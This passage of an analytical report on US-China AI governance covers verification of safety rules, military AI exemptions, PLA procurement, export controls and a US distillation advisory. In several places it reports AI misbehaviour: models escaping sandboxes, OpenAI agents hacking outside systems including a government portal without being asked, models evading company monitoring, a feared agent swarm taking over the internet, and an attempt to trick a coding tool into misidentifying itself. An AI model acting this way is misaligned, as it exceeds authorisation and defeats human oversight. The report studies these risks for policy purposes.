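The third row concerns open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. A developer can do little to withdraw them once people have downloaded copies. Zhao said publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. He also pointed out that China's guides on AI agents are not mandatory standards, and that no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it trains a model. A Chinese standards committee advises developers to check safety during training but does not require it. American law doesn't give evaluators such access either.

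Sheehan argues that China introduced its rules over four years "in a way that didn't dramatically slow down innovation". During that time Chinese companies went from trailing far behind to competing with the leading American models on price and often on quality. This is good evidence that a country can adopt binding rules without losing the race. It is weaker evidence that regulation does little to hold companies back, since nobody can observe how the same Chinese companies would have done without the rules. Sheehan calls the system flexible and constantly evolving, so regulators may have limited the burden by relaxing rules whenever they began to hurt companies.

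American sceptics can also reply that a content rule differs from a limit on dangerous capability. A company can satisfy a content rule by adding filters and training the model to refuse some requests, and the model keeps nearly all of its abilities. The testing standard that China's TC260 committee issued in 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic discrimination and breaches of trade secrets, but not helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. By contrast, a limit on how well models may find and exploit software flaws would force a company to give up an ability that paying customers and intelligence agencies both want.

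The Party wants companies to obey its content rules because the rules protect its hold on power. Their compliance shows that Beijing can enforce a rule it cares about, but not that it would enforce one it had accepted reluctantly in a bargain with Washington.

The same point weakens the American argument where the danger threatens the Party itself. On 1 September 2026, Zhao noted, China's internet regulator called for vigilance against models that get around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Chinese officials would not want a model that nobody can control any more than American officials would, and they would have their own reasons to punish a laboratory that was careless with one. The American argument is strongest about abilities that a state could use, such as hacking, and weakest about loss of control. But the same model may pose both dangers, and an inspector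 who found it in a Chinese laboratory might not be able to tell which one its makers had in mind.

Despite the record, Sheehan doubts that mutually binding agreements with real enforcement are possible now. He also warns Americans not to copy China's regulations, many of which conflict with free speech and with limits on the state's power over companies.

### What outsiders can see in American laboratories

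The American case rests on the assumption that outsiders would find out if an American laboratory broke a rule. Events in September 2026 gave this some support. Jacob Coxon, a senior researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote a letter warning of too little oversight, The National reported. On 29 September The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. A Chinese newspaper seems very unlikely to publish such a report about a state laboratory.

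But by the time Americans read about the warnings, OpenAI's agents had already broken into websites including an Australian government portal, which Hürriyet Daily News mentioned in November. Employees had known of the danger for months before readers of the American press did. A foreign government relying on the press would have found out just as late. Even then, a leak could not have shown that the companies had broken a binding promise, because they had made none. If they had made one, executives would have had more reason to keep the warnings secret.

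American law keeps some of the evidence from the public too. California exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of risk from internal use from its public-records law, according to CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks the state's legislation. The exemption is a sensible way to get companies to be frank, but it means that neither Chinese officials nor American voters can read these documents. In Washington, a June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and the administration kept the framework confidential. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework.

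Outside auditors will not fill the gap soon. Under the Accord, their reports go to a committee of the company's own board. New York requires no outside audit, and Illinois will not require one until 2028. If an auditor told the board how a model could evade the company's monitoring, and the company published only a reassuring summary, anyone who saw only the summary, in Beijing or elsewhere, would overestimate how well the monitoring worked.

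In one respect Chinese models are easier to examine than American ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so an American researcher can download and test them for months. A Chinese researcher can't do that with Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading models. But this testing wouldn't catch a secret violation, which would involve a model the company had not released.

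American laboratories are still easier to monitor than Chinese ones, but the difference is probably smaller than proponents of this argument assume, especially for a model that has not been released. In the uneven case of the previous section's toy example, the Americans needed 46% confidence that the other side would comply and the Chinese only 14%, but that assumed China would catch American cheating 90% of the time. If China caught it only half the time, the Americans would need 52% confidence and the Chinese 45%, so China would have almost as much reason as the United States to fear being the only one that complied.

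## Military AI research that safety commitments leave out

Almost all the rules compared so far leave out armies and intelligence agencies, either through an explicit clause or because the drafters never mentioned them. Even if China could see everything American companies do, it would still know little about the Pentagon's AI, and Americans who study Chinese companies learn only part of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is doing.

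### What the texts exempt

California's SB 53 has two clauses that can exempt military work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and the act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon hired a company to build a model for breaking into foreign networks, and the contract forbade the company to discuss it, the company could probably leave that model out of the risk summaries it sends to the state. California had little choice, since a state can't regulate the US armed forces.

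Chinese law puts the army under a different authority from civilian AI companies. The 2021 Data Security Law leaves the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the armed forces. The internet regulator can order a chatbot company to correct its model, but it has no comparable power over a PLA laboratory.

International promises have the same gap. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised nothing about military customers. Signatories that withhold sensitive details of their safety work from the public are supposed to share more of them with trusted bodies, including their home governments, so the rival government learns least. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, but the convention excludes national defence. China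 has not signed it.

Some companies once promised more than governments did, but a foreign government can hardly rely on a rule that a company can change at any time. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it deleted the phrase. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025.

If the United States and China barred all civilian developers from training models above an agreed size, either military could still take a model below the limit, train it further on radar images or stolen code, and connect it to weapons or a headquarters. This costs far less than training a large model from scratch, and the military could do it without the developer's knowledge if the model's weights were public. Each government worries about the other using AI for targeting, battle planning and hacking, and the agreement would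 restrict none of these.

A limit on training larger models would affect the American and Chinese armies in one respect, because both get much of their best AI from companies, which would have nothing newer to sell them. The effect would depend largely on how negotiators worded the military exemption. If it covered only what an army does with existing models, the limit would slow both armies along with everyone else. If it also covered companies working under military contract, a company could escape the limit by getting military sponsorship for its next model.

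### What outsiders know about Chinese military AI

The PLA describes its modernisation in three stages: mechanisation, "informatization" (digital networks) and "intelligentization" (building AI into command and combat). In its 2019 defence white paper, China described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. At the Party congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA has tried to use AI to speed up military decisions so that it can act before its adversaries.

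Speeches and white papers show what the PLA wants, but to find out what it buys, researchers read its procurement notices, in which it invites bids or names the winners. The PLA publishes many of these because a large buyer needs suppliers to know what it wants.

The most detailed public count of Chinese military AI contracts comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 won more than once, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. Established state defence companies led, but CSET found that newer suppliers and research institutions also appeared to play a consequential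 role. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners reported no state ownership.

The exemptions depend on a distinction between civilian and military AI that these figures make less clear. Many of the PLA's suppliers are private firms and universities, and some of them presumably sell the same software to hospitals or factories. A rule for civilian developers would apply to these suppliers, but it might not cover the part of their work that worries Americans.

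Two of the same researchers and their colleague Emelia Probasco later analysed thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years and published the results in *Foreign Affairs*. The PLA was testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships and finding targets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. It was also interested in drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems that make decisions on their own. Many requests set short deadlines, which allowed what the researchers called "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation", as quoted in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*.

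These counts depend heavily on the method. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) drew on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 and flagged 1,617 tenders by searching for Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". That is about 0.2% of the records, and far fewer than CSET found in two years. A search for "smart" would include a smart warehouse but miss a targeting system described in other words. Datenna also sells access to its data. According to both sources, the PLA is buying AI in many fields, but neither reliably measures how much.

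Some of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys comes from China's best-known AI companies. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models and could drive itself on combat-support missions. 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek models. It holds clearance for classified projects, but was banned from military procurement for a year for submitting false documents in a bid.

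In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. Testing those models for dangerous abilities before release would probably not have prevented this, because a model can pass tests for bioweapons and hacking and still be good at labelling pictures of warships.

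The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces is less informative than its official status suggests. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the latest edition came out on 23 December 2025 and called the Chinese buildup "historic". But the Pentagon report covers events only up to the start of 2025, as ANI's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) noted, so it leaves out even the landing barges that China unveiled that year. It also misses nearly all of the PLA's use of the model that made DeepSeek famous, which the company released in January 2025. One of the report's main revelations was a conventional missile that can reach parts of the United States. Satellites can photograph such a missile, but they would not show an army installing a new AI model, which can happen overnight.

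None of this evidence shows how well Chinese systems work. A procurement notice records what the PLA asked for or whom it paid, but the supplier may have delivered something useless. Classified contracts are missing, and the PLA's own institutes can do a lot of research while buying only computers. Outsiders therefore probably miss the most sensitive projects and overrate some of those they find. The notices mostly show the PLA adapting AI that others built. They neither show nor rule out that it is secretly training a frontier model, which is what American critics of a binding limit fear most.

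The supply of chips provides some indirect evidence about whether China's army could be running a hidden frontier project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to monitor the security effects of trade with China, reported in 2026 that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. It also thought that China still had much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). If so, a frontier project run by the army alone would take chips from Chinese companies that already have too few. The state could order a company to share its chips, and the commission found that Chinese companies had also rented Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. A hidden project is therefore possible, but it would strain China's chip supply, unlike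 adapting DeepSeek.

Analysts also disagree about how capable the PLA is. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) takes its title from a Chinese expression for an army weakened by a lack of war. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The sources for *Peace Disease* include sailors, pilots and soldiers from countries including Japan, India and Taiwan who had dealt directly with Chinese forces, and its final chapter is about exploiting the PLA's weaknesses. Xi has also removed most of the generals who sat on the Central Military Commission in 2023.

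The implications for AI are unclear. Commanders who have never fought may put more faith in a machine's advice, and Xi may prefer software to generals he distrusts. But a disorganised army may fail to make good use of the AI it buys. A 2021 CSET study estimated that the PLA was spending about as much on AI as the US military, but cautioned that the effect on the military balance was not yet known.

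### The American programme

The Pentagon has been much more open about its ambitions. Since September 2025 the Trump administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War. The Department of War (2026) issued a strategy on 9 January that opens with the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy requires the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

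The strategy also makes it easier to set safeguards aside. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It is a departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it. The strategy also requires the department to include "any lawful use" language in its contracts for AI services, Defense One (2026) reported. A supplier that accepts the clause gives up the right to forbid lawful uses.

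Anthropic insisted that the military must not use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026). At the time, Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one running on its classified systems. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude. American forces attacked Iran within days of the dispute starting, and Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) lists Claude among the AI tools the Pentagon used in that war.

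Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. That case concerned a different legal rule, and the judges split two to one. The majority thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse national-security work. They accepted that the company probably meant well, but held that the supply-chain-risk label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

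A commitment to keep AI under human control might require companies to build models that refuse to launch a strike unless a person approves it. If the Pentagon had not asked for this restriction, it could treat the restriction as a supply risk and buy from a competitor whose model would launch without approval. The problem would disappear if the US government made the commitment itself, because the Pentagon could then require the restriction in its contracts.

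The dispute gives some support to each country's fears. Anthropic argued with the government in public, took it to court and won one of its cases. American critics would point out that a Chinese company that refused to work for the PLA would have no comparable way to challenge its government. But the publicity didn't preserve the limits, and readers in Beijing saw the US government drop the supplier that had asked for them.

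On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that would require human accountability when the armed forces use AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November.

China's defence ministry had already complained in March, in response to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to companies' AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and warned of a future like the one in *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He also opposed using a lead in AI to "pursue absolute military dominance". China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, had made nearly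 the same objection in December 2021, the South China Morning Post reported, so the complaint predates Trump's return to office and is aimed at whoever is ahead. The PLA has itself requested systems that make decisions on their own, which makes the objection to algorithms harder to take at face value.

### Why each programme looks hidden to the other

American analysts have only partial information about the PLA. They can read thousands of its notices, but they can't question a Chinese general about them at a public hearing. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so an analyst who finds no evidence of a secret frontier project may reasonably treat that as weak evidence that none exists.

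Chinese analysts, by contrast, can read the American strategy in full, including its project names and talk of dominance, and can follow the lawsuits over unrestricted use. The published record ends there, because Claude ran on classified networks and the Pentagon does not publish test results for projects like Agent Network. A government that says it wants to dominate and then works in secret may look more threatening than one that says little.

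Open weights give American analysts an advantage. They can download the DeepSeek models that the PLA has built on and learn a good deal about the PLA's starting point, though not what it added. Chinese analysts can't do the same with the closed models that the Pentagon buys.

Military work seems closest to the version of the toy example in which each side catches only 20% of the other's cheating, so that both need 57% confidence. American critics are right that the United States could not see a secret PLA project, but China would probably be no better at finding a secret Pentagon project.

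### Attempts to limit military AI

Governments have tried since 2023 to agree on limits for military AI. The table shows what the United States and China did each time. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, military AI summit in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration, final version | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
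| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, summit in Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2025 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Against | Not among those against |
| February 2026 | Declaration, summit in A Coruña, Spain | Did not sign | Did not sign |
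| October 2026 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| November 2026 | Two-year UN mandate on autonomous weapons | Accepted | Accepted |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding, by Bessent's account | Agreed | Agreed |

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits, which are called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The first summit produced a general call to use military AI responsibly, which both powers could support. At the same summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it agree to review new weapons for legality, test them, train their users and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version included a sentence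 on human control over nuclear decisions, which the United States left out of the final version.

Later summits drew less support. In Seoul, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, including the United States but not China. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

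The UN talks have gone on longest. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. China has supported a binding ban on some autonomous weapons, but its definition of them is very narrow. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed prohibiting weapons that have all five of these characteristics:

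- enough explosive or other means to kill;
- no human intervention or control at any point in the task;
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started;
- killing regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- an ability to learn by itself and expand its functions beyond what people expect.

Mother Jones noted that many drones in the war in Ukraine use AI to steer themselves through the last 500 metres of an attack. China's proposed ban would allow these drones because a person takes part earlier in the task. It would also allow a swarm that chose and killed its own targets for an hour, as long as an officer could recall it. A weapon that attacked anyone, anywhere, and could not be stopped would meet four of the ban's tests, but the ban would still not cover it unless it could also learn. Few armies would want that weapon, since it might kill their own soldiers, and the law of war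 already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

China proposed regulating everything else, with each country choosing its own measures "based on their own national situation". Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that this leaves room for many of the weapons China is developing. China backs a treaty only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries have agreed on definitions and scope. In a later paper to the convention's members, China (2025) stressed consensus and a balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate military needs. This position carries little risk for Beijing, which can support a treaty in principle knowing that its conditions may never be met.

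The United States voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but against them in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, 163 countries voted to negotiate rules, and five voted against, including the United States, Russia and North Korea. China was one of nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Washington preferred non-binding guidelines, to be drafted over five years, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

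The conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November agreed to two more years of talks on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts may develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating a rule book at once. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians stalled on purpose while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. China was among the countries that said they supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

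Nuclear weapons are the only area where presidents of the two countries have put a limit on military AI in writing. After the November 2024 meeting in Lima, the White House statement and the Chinese summary both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The promise covers only that decision, so an AI system could still sort the radar warnings, estimate the chance that an attack was real and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree or disagree.

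A year later the United States voted against a UN resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain and France also voted no, although all three countries had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution covered whole command systems and looked forward to the elimination of nuclear weapons, so the three may have objected to those parts. Anyone suspicious of Washington could still take its vote as a retreat from its position in Lima.

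The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima statement and much less certain. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report cited by Rediff (2026). Bessent's account was more specific but inconsistent. According to The Straits Times, he said both that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover every autonomous drone shot, while the second would let a general order an attack and leave all later targeting decisions to machines.

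Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor the agreement, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. The American record makes the stricter reading hard to believe. At talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian delegates got the UN draft to drop a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. In November the US delegation mentioned the Shenzhen discussion of human control but still declined to support a binding treaty.

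The looser reading would require little change from either army. American commanders already order major operations themselves, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. China's idea of "human control" includes an officer's power to call a weapon back. Liao told VOA he agreed on the need to define which decisions must stay with people. He said researchers still had too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and should develop them "before paying a terrible price".

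## Why China reads Western AI safety proposals as containment

In March, China's defence ministry objected to American military AI and accused Washington of wanting to turn a technical lead into dominance. Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect the same aim behind American proposals to make civilian AI safer. They can suspect this even if they accept that the dangers are real, as long as they believe the rules would favour the country that writes them.

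Chinese suspicion of these proposals starts with the phrase "national security", which the United States has used to justify blacklisting Chinese companies and restricting their supply of chips. Because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, a proposal for AI safety can sound like another such restriction. A safety rule also requires someone to decide which models are dangerous, test them and penalize the ones that fail. Americans build most of the leading models and have the most practice in testing them, so a Chinese official can expect Americans to write the definitions, run the tests and fail many Chinese models. If every country slowed down instead, no one would need to judge individual models, but the United States would keep its lead, to China's disadvantage.

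Chinese commentators often conflate whether American safety proposals would hold China back with whether that is their main purpose. The evidence for the effect is much stronger than the evidence for the intent.

### Export controls and closed models, 2022 to 2026

Washington blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, but the policy that Chinese officials now complain about most dates from 2022. That September Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. It said that China would use them for weapons, military planning and surveillance of its own people, and did not cite the risk of AI escaping human control.

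| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce Department | Requires licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| October 2023 | Commerce Department | Extends the rule to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the first limit |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Blocks developers in China from connecting to its models |
| December 2024 | Commerce Department | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklists about 140 more companies, most of them Chinese |
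| January 2025 | Biden administration | Caps chip sales to most countries and restricts exports of the weights of the strongest closed models (the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May) |
| April 2025 | Trump administration | Halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then relents in July |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Refuses service to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are |
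| January 2026 | Trump administration | Clears the H200 for sale to China but holds back Nvidia's newer chips |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Gives its Mythos model to selected institutions only |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department | Restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |

The US government made the chip rules, but AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their models, for reasons such as the fear of being copied. A Chinese developer who can get neither the chips nor the models may not care much who restricted them.

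The chip rules have also changed along with the trade negotiations. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, and in December Trump asked for 25% on the H200. Taking a share of the revenue doesn't reduce any military risk the chips pose, so Chinese officials had some reason to conclude that "national security" was partly a bargaining position.

The same sales count against the containment reading, since a government determined to keep China down would hardly have allowed them. Nvidia argued that a ban would only push China to develop its own chips. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is ‘crazy’*, Amodei, who wanted the ban kept, said at Davos in January 2026 that selling the H200 was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Beijing distrusted even the chips it could buy, and in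 July 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions in the H20.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese leaders usually make the charge of containment in general terms. In July 2026, while calling for human control of AI, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted both phrases in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times). Neither phrase mentions a country, but no other country has restricted China's access to technology as much as the United States has.

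Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In an essay he posted on social media on 13 September, he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. He described models from Anthropic and OpenAI as a danger to China's critical infrastructure because they can find large numbers of software flaws. He also warned of foreign spies using AI to harvest data and "hostile forces" using it against China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". Chen thus sees American strength in AI as a large part of the safety problem, and an agreement that preserved it would leave his problem unsolved.

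Thorbecke reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September dialogue that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Such accounts sometimes try out positions that the foreign ministry would not state officially. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of their content senior officials have approved.

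Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses Anthropic's release of Mythos as an example in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Dong points out that US institutions wrote most of the standards for calling such a model dangerous, and wrote them for US products. When a developer later certifies a model as safe to release, outsiders learn little about who checked it. Some institutions get full access and others get none, and Dong thinks this division follows "geopolitical camps" more than safety records.

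Dong wrote that the terms "safety case", "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" had "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Responsible scaling means adding safeguards as models become more capable. A frontier threshold is the level above which special rules apply. In Dong's view, these terms protect certain companies and give export controls "a respectable name".

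Dong accepts that frontier models pose real dangers in cyber, biological and chemical security. But people can use the same language to justify shutting out a competitor, so an observer can't easily tell which purpose a speaker has. Dong also grants Washington's main complaint, that a Chinese safety pledge means little if no outsider can check it. The article proposes working on proof instead of waiting for trust, through third-party tests that others can repeat and records of a model's actions that its developer can't secretly change. Both countries would have to design these checks together.

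The complaint about Mythos is only partly fair. Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that could use it to repair their own software before attackers found the flaws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox used it to fix almost 20 times its usual monthly number of security bugs. Chinese users of the browser got those repairs too, but Chinese companies outside the programme could not use the model to check their own software. The paper also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". It adds that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. Chinese readers can make the same argument about the American government and Chinese infrastructure.

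### The distillation advisory

All these arguments came up in a single week of September 2026. It began on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, since at least late 2024. They called distillation a legitimate research technique, but said these companies had made it the core of their strategy and had got round American restrictions to do it.

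American companies do not offer their models in China, so the Chinese laboratories allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide the user's identity. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. Some campaigns tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. The agencies wrote that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into identifying itself as a MiniMax product.

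The advisory contains at least one mistake that Beijing could exploit. It dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources it names include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have given too early an end date, and the error hardly clears the other accused companies. But it is awkward in a public accusation that other governments have to take largely on trust.

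CISA, the NSA and the FBI described the harm from Chinese AI firms' campaigns against US models mainly as a loss of American advantage. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies wrote that the campaigns threatened "U.S. technological leadership", and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said they threatened "to close the gap" with American companies. A Chinese reader looking for a containment motive would find it stated openly in these remarks.

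The agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation, a practice that could also interfere with safety research. A Chinese researcher who asks an American model thousands of questions to test its safety could look much like a distiller, and would have no way of knowing whether the answers had been altered.

China's commerce ministry denied the charge and said that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

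### Amodei's essay and his reasons

Four days after the advisory, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and that an extra year or two for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

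The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on matters such as military uses of biology and AI systems that improve themselves, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026). Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order.

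In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted measures against distillation and better protection against model theft. If Washington carried these measures out well, he wrote, they would slow China "enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily Online quoted that sentence in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

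Amodei connected the two halves of the essay by arguing that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explained in *The Race to What?*. If they slowed more, the Chinese projects would overtake them, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps become able to "militarily dominate democracies".

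The time available for safety work therefore depends on the size of the US lead. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China is six to seven months behind. By Amodei's rule, that allows a slowdown of about half a year, much less than the year or two he wanted. The same analysis estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely, through distillation and other means. Cutting off that help would roughly double the time available. In Amodei's argument, then, chip controls and measures against distillation make the slowdown possible, and much of the burden falls on China.

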